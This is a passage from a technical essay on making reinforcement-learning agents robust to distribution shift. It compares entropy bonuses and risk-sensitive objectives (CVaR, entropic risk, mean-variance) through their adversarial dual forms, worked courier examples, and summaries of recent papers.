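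In another test, the puck jumped in a random direction 20 steps into the episode. Agents trained with different values of α all did well without the jump, but only the one with the largest α coped with big jumps.

In the third task, the agents had to fit a peg into a hole, and an algorithm searched for the displacement of the hole that most reduced each agent's performance. Both agents succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small. Only the entropy-regularised agent still solved the task at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither agent solved it at larger displacements.

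Entropy regularisation can work better than simply adding random noise to an agent's actions, because the agent learns where acting randomly does little harm. Eysenbach and Levine trained agents to cross a plane with penalised regions near the start, then added a new obstacle further on. The entropy-regularised agent kept to a narrow path past the penalised regions and then varied its route, so it often got round the obstacle. An ordinary agent with random noise added to its actions also got round the obstacle, but it entered the penalised regions on the way.

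They also compared SAC with two methods that train an adversary alongside the agent, on three simulated tasks (running, walking and hopping) in which the robot's mass changed after training. Over five random seeds, SAC with a large α was at least competitive with both. When they gave the adversarial methods larger networks, one outperformed SAC on the hopping task at high masses.

Their test of changed rewards is less informative. They scored agents on r − log π(a|s), the worst-case reward from the theory, and only the entropy-regularised agent did well. The average of that quantity is the ordinary return plus the policy entropy, so the test came close to scoring every agent on the entropy-regularised agent's own training objective.

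In all the positive results, the change left another way to finish the task, and the agent had practised it. If a barrier had blocked every route, both agents would have failed.

### Staying away from the edge

An entropy bonus can also make an agent safer even when the agent does not act randomly. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) builds on the fact that an agent has fewer safe moves beside a cliff. On the paper's grid, an agent in an open cell can choose among four moves, so its policy can have an entropy of up to log 4 = 1.39. Beside the cliff, only three moves are safe, so a safe policy can have an entropy of at most log 3 = 1.10.

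The agent therefore loses up to 0.29 × α of bonus on each step beside the cliff. With α = 4, one of the values in the study, this loss can reach 1.15, which is more than the penalty of 1 for an extra step. Cells two steps from the cliff also lose some value, because random moves from there often end beside the cliff. As α rises, the agent's most likely path moves further from the edge and takes longer to reach the goal.

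The grid has a fence that makes the fatal moves unavailable. In most environments the agent has to learn to avoid them, so Massiani and colleagues add a penalty for failure. An agent that chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q/α) gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe. But they prove that a large enough penalty pushes the probability of each fatal action below any level the designer chooses, and that the most likely action is then safe. The penalty has to grow with α, because a large enough entropy bonus outweighs any fixed penalty.

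To test whether this caution helps against disturbances, they trained SAC without noise on two standard tasks, using 25 random seeds for each α. In testing, the agent always chose its most likely action, and they added random noise to that action. One task was to lean a pendulum towards a target angle of 40° without letting it fall past 90°. The other was to make a one-legged robot hop forward without falling. The table gives the share of test episodes that ended without a failure.

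| α | Pendulum, noise up to 1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 100% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 92% | 89% | 83% |

Noise of up to 1.6 is a severe test for the pendulum, whose strongest possible action is 2, so the improvement from 0% to 98% is striking. The hopper improves less steadily, and its results vary widely between seeds (±33 percentage points at α = 1.0 with noise).

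The return without noise fell as α rose. The pendulum stood more upright, further from its target, and the hopper moved more slowly. At high α, some hoppers learned to stand still. The table counts these as successes because they did not fall, so it overstates how well the agents performed the task.

### The cost of acting at random

A random agent sometimes takes a worse action by design, which reduces the reward by 5% in the two-action example. In a task that needs one particular action ten times in a row, an agent that takes it with probability 0.73 succeeds only 4% of the time. The objective partly accounts for this, because when a mistake would lose a lot of reward, the gap between the action values is large and exp(Q/α) puts nearly all the probability on the best action.

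Many researchers avoid the problem by training a random policy and then testing only its most likely action. Eysenbach and Levine objected in 2019 that this practice suggests the random policy was never the right thing to optimise. The viability results are a good reply, since the bonus changed the most likely action as well. But an agent that takes only the most likely action loses the guarantee against changed rewards, which applies to the random policy. In the two-action example, the most likely action is always the first, so this agent gets 0 when the first reward disappears.

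Randomness can also be the right choice at test time. Suppose a customer always answers the same one of two doors, and the courier thinks it is the front door with probability 0.9. The courier has no memory and keeps trying until somebody answers. If it tries the front door with probability q, the expected number of attempts is 0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q). If it always tries the front door, it will never succeed with a customer who answers the back. Choosing by coin toss takes 2 attempts on average, and the best choice, q = 0.75, takes 1.6. Eysenbach and Levine prove that the best strategy in general is to try each option in proportion to the square root of its probability, and show that a maximum-entropy agent with a suitable reward does this. A courier with a memory would need only 1.1 attempts on average, because it could try the front door once and then the back.

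*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) raises a more serious problem, which choosing the most likely action does not solve. In its example, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1, and the sign determines where it goes next. A negative number leads to a good state, where a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and any other number loses 20. A positive number leads to a bad state, where every choice loses 1. An agent that can aim precisely should go to the good state.

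With α = 1, the entropy-regularised agent chooses the bad state. Its value for a state is the log-sum-exp over the available actions, which here is an integral. Ignoring discounting, the good state is worth log(0.2 × e) = −0.61, because only a narrow range of actions is useful, and the bad state is worth log(2 × e⁻¹) = −0.31, because every action there is equally good. SAC did learn to choose the bad state, while PPO chose the good one. The preference reverses when α falls below about 0.87. Zhang and colleagues also prove that adding such traps can change the entropy-regularised policy in any state arbitrarily, while leaving the highest-return policy unchanged.

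The effect seems to occur in realistic tasks too. With five random seeds per task, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, all of which require precise actions. It did better on three other tasks, where the bonus helped it to avoid getting stuck in poor behaviour during training. SAC and PPO differ in more than entropy, so this comparison alone is weak evidence about the bonus. But when Zhang and colleagues changed SAC to ignore the bonus wherever it greatly altered the action values, SAC controlled the vehicle and quadrotor better. They do not offer this as a practical method, because checking the values across all actions takes too much computation in large problems.

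These experiments tested agents in their training conditions, so they measure how much entropy regularisation reduces performance there, but not how much it helps under distribution shift. In both cliff-like examples, the entropy bonus steers the agent away from states with few safe actions. This helps when those states are dangerous, but keeps the agent from succeeding when the only successful route passes through them.

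### Choosing α

The effect of a given α depends on the scale of the reward. If the two rewards were 10 and 8 and α stayed at 0.2, the agent would take the first action with probability 0.99995, and the protection would be gone. If they were 0.1 and 0.08, it would choose almost at random. Even within one paper, Eysenbach and Levine used α = 0.01 for pushing a puck and α = 10 for pressing a button.

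Many versions of SAC adjust α automatically to keep the policy entropy near a target. This accounts for the reward's scale, but the designer must then choose the target. Massiani and colleagues warn that a minimum level of entropy can make parts of the environment unreachable, just as a large fixed α can.

More entropy does not always give more robustness. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) trained PPO agents to control two chaotic systems, with ten agents at each of five entropy coefficients, then added noise to the observations. On one system, the agents lost less performance to noise as the coefficient rose. On the other, robustness improved up to a point and then fell at the highest coefficient.

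In that study the bonus faded to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the agents spent the rest of training on the same objective. The differences between them persisted, which suggests that an early bonus can steer training towards a more robust solution. Massiani and colleagues, however, advise against fading the bonus out when robustness is the aim. Neither study compared a temporary bonus with a permanent one. Designers would be safest testing several values of α under plausible changes to the environment, which requires some of the forecasting that entropy regularisation seemed to avoid.

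### Language models

When developers train language models by reinforcement learning, an action is the choice of the next word or word fragment, and entropy bonuses mainly encourage exploration. Developers also commonly penalise the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one it started as. The derivation by Brekelmans and colleagues also covers this penalty, with the reference model replacing the uniform choice. The imaginary adversary then lowers the reward for whatever the model does more often than the reference model did. The penalty therefore hedges against errors in the reward, which is useful when the reward is an estimate of what people prefer. The derivation does not address how to cope with unfamiliar prompts.

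## The case for risk-sensitive objectives

An entropy bonus protects an agent by spreading its choices over several actions. A risk-sensitive objective instead changes which outcomes the agent prefers, and can leave its choices entirely predictable. The agent accepts a lower average return in exchange for returns that vary less. The designer must choose a measure of risk and how strongly to apply it, but doesn't need to forecast what will change.

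Risk-sensitivity is connected to robustness because a policy whose return depends heavily on luck can lose more when the odds get worse than a policy with steady returns. This informal argument has an exact version for the best-known risk measures.

### Three measures of risk

Suppose the courier has to choose between two jobs. One earns 20 with probability 0.8 and loses 20 with probability 0.2, and the other always earns 10. The risky job earns 12 on average, so an agent that maximises the average return R always takes it.

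A *mean-variance* objective subtracts a penalty for spread:

E[R] − λ × Var[R].

The variance of the risky job is 0.8 × 8² + 0.2 × 32² = 256, so the agent turns the job down once λ exceeds about 0.008. This objective has a weakness, because it penalises good surprises as well as bad ones. With λ = 0.05, a free coin toss that pays 100 or nothing scores 50 − 0.05 × 2500 = −75, so the agent prefers a certain payoff of nothing, which scores 0.

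*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction c of outcomes. The worst half of the risky job's outcomes consists of the 0.2 probability of losing 20 and 0.3 of probability from the good outcome, which returns 20, so its CVaR at c = 0.5 is (0.2 × −20 + 0.3 × 20)/0.5 = 4. CVaR never penalises unexpectedly high returns, but it ignores everything outside the chosen fraction. At c = 0.2 the job's CVaR is −20, and it would still be −20 if the good outcome returned 2,000.

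The *entropic risk measure* uses all the outcomes and gives the low ones more weight:

ρ_β(R) = (1/β) log E[exp(β × R)], with β negative for a risk-averse agent.

At β = −0.02, the average inside the logarithm is 0.8 × e^(−0.4) + 0.2 × e^(0.4) = 0.835, so the job is worth log(0.835)/(−0.02), or about 9.0. The measure approaches the ordinary average as β approaches 0, and the worst outcome as β becomes very negative. A positive β makes the agent risk-seeking, so at β = 0.02 the same job is worth 14.2. Some papers reverse the sign of β.

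| Objective | Strength | Value of the risky job | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | none | 12 | the risky job |
| Mean-variance | λ = 0.005 | 10.7 | the risky job |
| Mean-variance | λ = 0.01 | 9.4 | the sure 10 |
| CVaR | c = 0.9 | 11.1 | the risky job |
| CVaR | c = 0.5 | 4 | the sure 10 |
| Entropic | β = −0.01 | 10.6 | the risky job |
| Entropic | β = −0.02 | 9.0 | the sure 10 |

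The mean-variance and entropic values are close because one approximates the other. The logarithm of E[exp(βR)] has the power series β × mean + (β²/2) × variance + (β³/6) × third central moment + …, and dividing by β gives

ρ_β(R) ≈ mean + (β/2) × variance, for small β.

At β = −0.02 this is 12 − 2.56 = 9.44. The next term, which measures how lopsided the outcomes are, subtracts another 0.41, giving 9.03, almost exactly the true value. The two-term approximation gets worse quickly as β moves further from zero. At β = −0.3 it gives the job a value of −26.4, which is below the worst possible outcome, while the exact value is −14.6. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori et al., 2026) criticises mean-variance methods for this reason, because two moments are enough to describe an agent with almost no risk aversion, but the omitted terms matter at moderate levels.

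With the entropic measure, a change of units can reverse the agent's preference, as *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) points out. At β = −0.01, the courier takes the risky job when the payoffs are in dollars. In cents, the payoffs are ±2,000 against a sure 1,000, the risky job is worth about −1,839, and the courier refuses it. The designer therefore has to adjust β to the scale of the reward, as with the entropy coefficient. CVaR avoids the problem because c is a fraction and does not depend on the units.

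### An adversary that changes the odds

The entropy bonus turned out to be equivalent to an imaginary adversary that alters rewards. The entropic risk measure has a similar adversary, which alters the probabilities of the outcomes. For negative β,

ρ_β(R) = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + KL(Q‖P)/|β| }.

Here P stands for the probabilities in training, Q for the altered ones, and KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q log(Q/P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The adversary picks the Q that minimises the average return plus a penalty for moving away from P. The penalty is smaller when β is more negative, so a more risk-averse agent prepares for larger changes.

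The proof takes a few lines. Let Q\* be the probabilities proportional to P × exp(βR). By definition log(Q\*/P) = βR − log E[exp(βR)], which rearranges to R = ρ_β(R) + log(Q\*/P)/β. Averaging this over any Q and adding the charge gives

E_Q[R] + KL(Q‖P)/|β| = ρ_β(R) + KL(Q‖Q\*)/|β|.

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when Q = Q\*. The minimum is therefore ρ_β(R), and Q\* is the adversary's best choice.

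For the risky job at β = −0.02, Q\* raises the probability of the bad outcome from 0.20 to 0.2 × e^(0.4)/0.835 = 0.357. The average return under Q\* is 20 × 0.643 − 20 × 0.357 = 5.70. The divergence is 0.0668, so the divergence term is 0.0668/0.02 = 3.34. Adding this to the average return gives 9.04, the same value as before.

The formula also guarantees that, under any altered probabilities Q, the average return is at least ρ_β(R) − KL(Q‖P)/|β|. If the bad outcome's probability rose to 0.5, the bound would be 9.04 − 11.16 = −2.1, and the true average would be 0. The bound equals the true average only when that probability is 0.357.

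Risk aversion has the effect a designer would want here. The risky job is better on average only while the chance of the bad outcome is below 0.25, and an agent with β = −0.02 already turns it down at 0.20. Compared with an agent that maximised the average at 0.20, it averages 2 less per job if the chance stays there, but 4.3 more if the chance rises to 0.357.

CVaR has a dual form too, with a cap in place of the charge:

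CVaR_c(R) = min over Q of E_Q[R], where no outcome's probability may exceed 1/c times its probability under P.

At c = 0.5 the adversary can double the chance of the bad outcome to 0.4, and the average falls to 4, as calculated above. At c = 0.8 it can raise the chance to 0.25, which brings the average to 10 and leaves the agent indifferent between the jobs. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) calls 1/c the adversary's budget.

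*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation* (Clavier, Allassonnière and Le Pennec, 2022) uses a third version, which limits the adversary to distributions within a small chi-square divergence of P. The worst average is then the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The risky job has a standard deviation of 16, so a multiple of 0.125 gives 12 − 2 = 10, which again corresponds to raising the bad outcome's probability to 0.25.

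### From one job to a whole episode

An episode has many steps, and an adversary that alters the distribution of the total return is hard to relate to a change in the environment. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, makes the connection for episodes of fixed length without discounting. He proves that maximising the entropic value of the total return leads to the same best actions as a robust problem in which the adversary alters the transition probabilities at every step and pays a Kullback–Leibler charge each time. (The published formulas weight the charge by the risk parameter, although his definition requires its reciprocal.)

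His other result is that when CVaR is applied afresh at each step, the best actions are the same as in a worst-case problem where an adversary can multiply any transition probability by up to 1/c at every step. In both cases the agent can solve the robust problem by working backwards with a Bellman equation, and the only extra work is to calculate a risk measure where the ordinary equation takes an average. The designer doesn't have to train a second network to attack the agent. For a designer who wants robustness with little extra computation, this is probably the best argument for risk-sensitivity.

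*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves the corresponding result for CVaR applied once, to the whole discounted return. The adversary can still multiply transition probabilities, but the product of the factors along any path through the episode cannot exceed 1/c. Because all the steps share this limit, the adversary cannot arrange the worst case at every step.

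The difference is large even over two steps. If the courier takes the risky job twice, with c = 0.2, the total is 40 with probability 0.64, 0 with probability 0.32 and −40 with probability 0.04. The worst fifth of outcomes contains all of the −40s and half of the 0s, so the CVaR of the total is (0.04 × −40)/0.2 = −8. Applying CVaR at each step gives −20 for each job and −40 for the pair, the same as if both losses were certain. Over ten jobs, the result is the total from ten losses in a row, which has a probability of about one in ten million.

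Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh call step-by-step CVaR a poor approximation to the CVaR of the whole return. They also object that its value depends on when outcomes are learned as well as on the returns themselves. The courier's two jobs would together be worth −8 if it learned both results at the end of the day, but −40 if it learned them one at a time, even though the distribution of earnings is the same.

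The entropic measure doesn't have this problem. Without discounting, the two jobs are worth 9.04 each and 18.08 together, whether the agent applies the measure once or twice. This follows from the tower property, ρ_β(X) = ρ_β(ρ_β(X given Y)). Hau and colleagues note that among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the return, only the entropic family has this property, which includes the average and the minimum as its two extremes.

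Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) warn in *RASR* against overstating the equivalence of risk and robustness. Risk-averse problems are known to reduce to standard robust ones only if their risk measure is consistent over time. CVaR of the whole return is not. The shared budget in the theorem by Chow and colleagues also does not fit the standard robust problem, where an adversary chooses separately in every state.

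### Why the risk parameter has to decay

Discounting breaks the neat behaviour of the entropic measure. The reason is the same as for dollars and cents: a discounted reward is a reward in smaller units. Multiplying the return by γ is equivalent to multiplying the risk parameter by γ,

ρ_β(γX) = γ × ρ_βγ(X),

so a decision t steps ahead calls for the parameter βγ^t. Hau and colleagues use this to derive a Bellman equation for the entropic value of the whole discounted return:

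v_t(s) = max over a of ρ_βγ^t( r(s, a) + γ × v_(t+1)(s′) ).

The agent becomes less risk-averse as the episode goes on. It is indifferent between the two jobs at a risk parameter of about −0.0141. With β = −0.02 and γ = 0.99, it therefore takes the sure 10 if the choice comes at step 35 or earlier, and the risky job if the choice comes later, because discounting has by then made the stakes too small for avoiding the risk to be worthwhile.

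The best policy thus depends on the time as well as the state, even when the episode never ends. It also looks inconsistent, because an agent that started planning again at step 36 with β = −0.02 would refuse the job it would accept under its original plan. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) studies how such policies eventually stop changing with time. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, prove that a designer can approximate the best policy by tracking time up to some horizon and then switching to an ordinary policy that ignores risk.

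Moghimi and colleagues also give an example of how risk and discounting interact. An agent on a grid can walk to one of six targets, and the safer ones tend to be further away. With γ = 0.8, an agent that maximises the average return walks four moves to a target that gives a reward of 70 or 0 with equal probability. An agent with β = −0.5 walks six moves to a target that gives 40 or 10, and one with β = −1.5 walks eight moves to a guaranteed 20. When they replaced γ^t with hyperbolic discounting, 1/(1 + t), the average-maximising agent chose a nearer target and the two risk-averse agents chose more distant ones. A designer who tunes γ to make training stable, as many do, therefore also changes how the agent handles risk.

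A simpler approach is to keep β fixed and accept the step-by-step objective:

U(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × ρ_β(U(s′)) }.

Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove that this equation has a unique solution and that repeatedly improving the policy will find it. They also show that, for any given policy, the gap between its step-by-step and whole-return values shrinks in proportion to |β| as β approaches zero. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) treats the two objectives as different design choices. A whole-return objective may let the agent enter a dangerous state as long as the risk of the entire episode stays acceptable, whereas a step-by-step objective discourages it from entering such states. That can be either what the designer wants or far too cautious. Enders and colleagues build the entropic measure into soft actor-critic, and a later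 section explains which of these risks their algorithm penalises.

Risk aversion also makes learning slower. Mortensen and Talebi show that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as exp(|β|/(1 − γ)). With |β| = 0.1, this factor is 2.7 for γ = 0.9 and about 22,000 for γ = 0.99. This is probably because a few very bad episodes can dominate an average of exponentials, so the agent can't estimate it well until it has seen enough of them. The bound applies to the hardest environments, and typical ones may need far fewer samples, but it suggests that learning is especially slow when strong risk aversion is combined with a long horizon.

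### A Bellman equation that was wrong

CVaR of the whole return is harder to optimise, because the best next action depends on the reward collected so far in the episode. A courier trying to avoid a terrible day can take a gamble if it has already earned 60, but perhaps not if it has lost 10. One sound method adds the running total to the state, but the agent must then learn a value for every state at every possible total.

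Chow and colleagues proposed a more efficient method. They added the current risk level to the state, as a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the adversary's budget is left, and wrote a Bellman equation in which the agent and the adversary take turns. They believed the equation gave the best policy for every risk level at once, and many later papers adopted it. Eight years later, *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) presented a one-step example in which the equation gives the wrong answer.

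In the example, c = 0.5, and a coin toss decides the starting state. In the lucky state, the agent receives 10. In the unlucky state, it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. If it always picks the sure 0, the worst half of its outcomes are all 0, so its CVaR is 0. If it always gambles, the worst half is a 0.2 chance of −50 and a 0.3 chance of 10, so its CVaR is −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the equation gives 4.

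The error arises because the equation lets the agent pick its action after seeing ζ, the weight that the adversary puts on the unlucky state, whereas a real agent has to commit to a policy first. The cautious policy is worth 10 − 10ζ, which falls to 0 when ζ = 1. In the equation, however, the agent would switch to the gamble at ζ = 1. The gamble is worth 40 at that weight because the adversary has used up its budget on the starting state and can't make the gamble's odds any worse. The adversary therefore does best at ζ = 0.6, where both actions are worth 4, but no policy that a real agent could commit to is worth 4.

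Hau and colleagues prove that a finer grid of risk levels does not fix the method. The method does calculate the CVaR of a fixed policy correctly, and they suspect that this is why the mistake went unnoticed for so long. Godbout and Durand construct an environment in which no single policy that depends on the state and the risk level can be best for every initial risk level. They advise training a separate policy for each risk level the designer cares about.

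### Changes that leave no trace in training

The most serious objection to risk-sensitivity as a route to robustness is that an agent can only calculate a risk measure from the returns it gets in training. Suppose one of the courier's routes crosses a bridge that never closed in training, so it always earned 20, while a detour always earned 10. The bridge route's returns have no variance, so its CVaR and entropic value are both 20 at every setting. However risk-averse the agent is, it will take the bridge, even in a town where the bridge is out and the trip loses 20.

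The dual forms partly answer this objection. They show that a risk-averse agent prepares for an environment in which the bad outcomes it met in training are more common. Many real shifts are of this kind. In the grid with 25 delivery zones, a zone with 1% of the demand occasionally produces parcels. If collecting them goes badly, the adversary can make them more frequent, without the designer having to specify which zones might become busier.

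But the adversary can only multiply existing probabilities, so it cannot make an outcome possible if that outcome has zero probability in training. Both Osogami's theorem and the cap in the CVaR formula impose this restriction. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, call it a blind spot. They demonstrate it with a close relative of the entropic measure that considers every distribution within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of P. When they raised the loss from a disaster with zero probability under P from 50 to 1,000, the risk measure did not change.

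Risk-sensitive agents give events that were rare in training nearly as little weight as events that never occurred. If the bridge was closed on one training day in a thousand, an agent with β = −0.02 would value the route at 19.94, because the adversary raises the chance of closure only from 0.1% to about 0.2%. β would have to be about −0.23 for the agent to prefer the detour, some sixteen times the level at which it refuses the original risky job. An agent trained on CVaR would have to optimise for only the worst 0.4% of outcomes to prefer the detour. Either setting would make the agent extremely cautious about everything else.

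Ganguly and Křetínský suggest a different adversary, penalised by how far it moves probability (the Wasserstein distance) rather than by how unlikely the result was before. In their test with the growing disaster, the new measure rose by 807.5. The Wasserstein distance can treat a closed bridge as close to an open one, but somebody has to include the closed bridge among the possible states and decide how close it is to the others, which requires much of the forecasting that risk-sensitivity was supposed to avoid.

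Lasting shifts are a problem for whole-return CVaR even when they introduce no new outcomes. At c = 0.2 the adversary's budget is 5. Raising the chance of the bad outcome from 0.20 to 0.25 multiplies the probability of one loss by 1.25 and of eight losses in a row by 5.96, which exceeds the budget. This objective therefore does not guard against a small, permanent worsening of the odds if the courier takes more than seven such jobs. Step-by-step measures do cover lasting changes, but they are excessively cautious, as seen earlier.

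The experiment by Clavier and colleagues suggests that the practical benefit can go beyond what the dual forms guarantee. They trained simulated robots to hop, walk and run, with a penalty on the standard deviation of the return. They kept each robot's mass fixed in training, then tested the agents with the mass changed to between half and twice its original value. With a suitable penalty, the agents outperformed standard SAC on all three robots, and the hopping and walking robots often did better even at the original mass. The simulator's physics is deterministic, so the variation in returns must have come from random starting positions and the agents' random actions. Perhaps a gait that rarely leads to a fall under these small disturbances also works better with a heavier body.

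The evidence is modest. Each point averages only 20 test runs. The best penalty differed between robots (about 5 for the hopper and 2 for the walker), and the designer of a real system would have to find it without access to the test conditions. On the running robot, too strong a penalty lowered average performance. The agents also had an entropy bonus, and a theorem in the next section proves that such a bonus can sometimes make CVaR worse.

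A more reliable remedy for the blind spot is to put the uncertainty into the training environment, so that the risk measure can account for it. Suppose the designer doesn't know whether the risky job fails with probability 0.1 or 0.3 and considers both equally likely. If the simulator redraws this probability before every job, this has no effect, because each job still fails with probability 0.2. Hau and colleagues prove more generally that when the dynamics are redrawn independently at every step, an entropic objective that covers both chance and uncertainty about the dynamics is the same as one that uses the average dynamics.

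The result is different if the simulator draws the failure rate once each morning and keeps it all day. Suppose the courier has β = −0.01 and commits to ten jobs of one kind. Ten safe jobs earn 100, and ten risky jobs earn 120 on average, whether the failure rate is always 0.2 or is 0.1 on some days and 0.3 on others. When the rate is known to be 0.2, the risky jobs have an entropic value of 106, and the courier takes them. When the rate varies, their value drops to 97.5, and the courier chooses the safe jobs. An agent that maximises the average would take the risky jobs in both cases, so at this β the change of decision requires both risk aversion and a varying failure rate.

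*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) goes further and gives each kind of uncertainty its own risk measure. Its example is a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the true distribution of incomes. If the two uncertainties are merged, the policymaker calculates the average of the lowest 5% of a single combined distribution. Keeping them separate lets the policymaker calculate the average income of the poorest 5% under each plausible distribution, then average over the least favourable half of those results. A designer could similarly be very cautious about a mistaken map of demand while tolerating an ordinary run of bad luck, which a single β does not allow.

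## Can an entropy bonus protect against changed dynamics or bad luck?

The guarantee for policy entropy covers changes in rewards. A courier is more likely to meet closed streets, which change the dynamics, or a run of bad luck under the usual odds. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) examines how well an entropy bonus can protect against either. It also studies a bonus for state entropy, which rewards the agent for spreading its visits over many states.

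### Lanes and streets

Let d(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, with later steps discounted. The state-entropy objective is

max over π of E[r] + α × H(d), where H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

and E[r] is the average reward per step. In the same per-step form, the policy-entropy objective replaces H(d) with the average of H(π(·|s)) over the states the agent visits.

Ashlag and colleagues describe policy entropy as adding noise along one dominant route, and state entropy as spreading visits over several good ones. Suppose two streets lead from the depot to a customer. Each is ten blocks long and has two lanes, and the courier can switch lanes at every block. The table counts only the 40 cells of the two streets and ignores discounting.

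| What the courier uses | Policy entropy per step | State entropy | Trips completed if the first street closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane of the first street | 0 | 2.30 | 0% |
| Both lanes of the first street | 0.69 | 3.00 | 0% |
| One lane of each street | 0.07 | 3.00 | 50% |
| Both lanes of both streets | 0.76 | 3.69 | 50% |

Using the second street adds little policy entropy because the courier chooses between streets at only one step in ten. But it doubles the number of cells the courier visits, so it adds as much state entropy as using the second lane.

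The difference matters when the second street is slightly worse. If it earns 0.5 less reward per trip and α = 0.1, a courier with a policy-entropy bonus takes it on 0.7% of trips, and one with a state-entropy bonus on 38%. Policy entropy would need α = 1 to produce the same split, which would also encourage random actions that reduce reward at all the other steps.

An older method, from *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar et al., 2020), pursues the same idea more directly by training several policies at once. A second network predicts from the visited states which policy is in use, and each policy receives a bonus for being easy to recognise, provided its return stays close to the best available. After a change, the agent tries each policy for one episode and keeps the one that does best. With one policy per street, a courier would lose at most one trip to a closure, like the courier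 with a memory in the two-street town.

### Two adversaries

The adversary behind policy entropy lowers the reward of an action by α log(n × π(a|s)), where n is the number of actions. Ashlag and colleagues repeat the derivation with states in place of actions. With S states, the new adversary lowers the reward in state s by

α log( S × d(s) ),

and the worst-case average reward is E[r] + α(H(d) − log S). If the adversary has an additional budget ε, both the rewards and the guarantee fall by a further ε. (The published formula for the worst-case reward omits the α log S that this guarantee requires.)

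Suppose the courier uses both lanes of the first street and never takes the second. At most blocks, it chooses between two lanes with equal probability, so the policy-entropy adversary cannot lower the reward there. That adversary can lower the reward only at the depot, where the courier ignores two of the four lanes, and the reduction is α log(4 × ½) = 0.69α. The state-entropy adversary takes 0.69α off the reward in every cell of the first street, because half the cells get all the traffic. The courier therefore loses ten times as much reward per trip to the state-entropy adversary.

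The policy-entropy adversary gains nothing by concentrating on states the agent visits often. If the agent spends a tenth of its time in a state, lowering every reward there by 1 takes 0.1 off the average reward and uses up 0.1 of the budget, and this ratio is the same in every state. The state-entropy adversary has a budget that counts all states equally, so it does best by attacking the states the agent visits most.

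The size of the uncertainty set depends on α. If Δ(s) is the reduction in state s, the adversary may choose any reductions that satisfy

α log( (1/S) Σ exp(Δ(s)/α) ) ≤ ε.

As α approaches zero, this becomes a limit on the largest reduction in any state. As α grows without bound, it becomes a limit on the average reduction, so the adversary can concentrate the whole amount in one place. For the grid of 25 delivery zones with ε = 0.04, the most it can take from one zone while leaving the others alone is:

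| α | Largest reduction in one zone |
|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| very large | 1.00 |

A larger α therefore protects against more concentrated changes. It also weakens the guarantee by α(log S − H(d)), which is zero only if the agent divides its time evenly between all the states.

A larger set doesn't necessarily contain more serious threats, though. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Suppose a firm pays the courier 5 each time it leaves the depot and takes 5 back each time it returns. Both rewards change a lot, but over whole round trips no policy earns more or less than before.

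Liu and colleagues remove such components from the reward during training, re-estimating them from each new batch of experience before they update the policy. In theory this leaves the best achievable worst case unchanged, so any benefit must come from easier training. When they trained with an entropy bonus, removing the components raised average scores on all eight of their robot and video-game tasks, by 9% to 38%. The size of the set is therefore a misleading measure of protection, because much of the set may consist of changes that don't affect what the agent should do.

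### A courier paid by the hour

If an agent receives the same reward at every step, whatever state it is in, changing the dynamics cannot lower its return. Ashlag and colleagues use this to prove that adding an entropy bonus is never exactly equivalent to optimising for the worst case over dynamics.

Let Ω(π, P) be any bonus that depends only on the policy and the training dynamics. Both kinds of entropy fit this description. Suppose that, for every reward function, adding Ω gave exactly the worst-case average reward over some set of dynamics P̃:

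E_P[r] + Ω(π, P) = min over P̃ of E_P̃[r].

The set may depend on π and P, but not on the rewards. If every action in every state earns the same reward c, the agent collects c at each step under any dynamics, so the equation becomes c + Ω = c, and Ω must be 0. Since Ω doesn't depend on the rewards, it must also be 0 for every other reward function. This holds for any π and P, so only a bonus that is always zero satisfies the equation.

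The equivalence for changed rewards survives this test, because an adversary that can alter rewards can lower c itself.

The theorem rules out only a formula that gives the exact worst-case return for every reward function. An entropy bonus can still lead to the right policy in a particular problem. In the two-street town where either street might be the open one, the best worst-case policy without memory was to pick a street by coin toss, and a courier with a large enough entropy bonus picks each street with nearly equal probability.

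Nor does the theorem exclude a lower bound, which only has to stay at or below the true return. The bound that Eysenbach and Levine sought for policy entropy is of this kind, and Ashlag and colleagues prove a version for state entropy. Write d̃(s) for the share of time the agent spends in state s after the change. For all dynamics that satisfy

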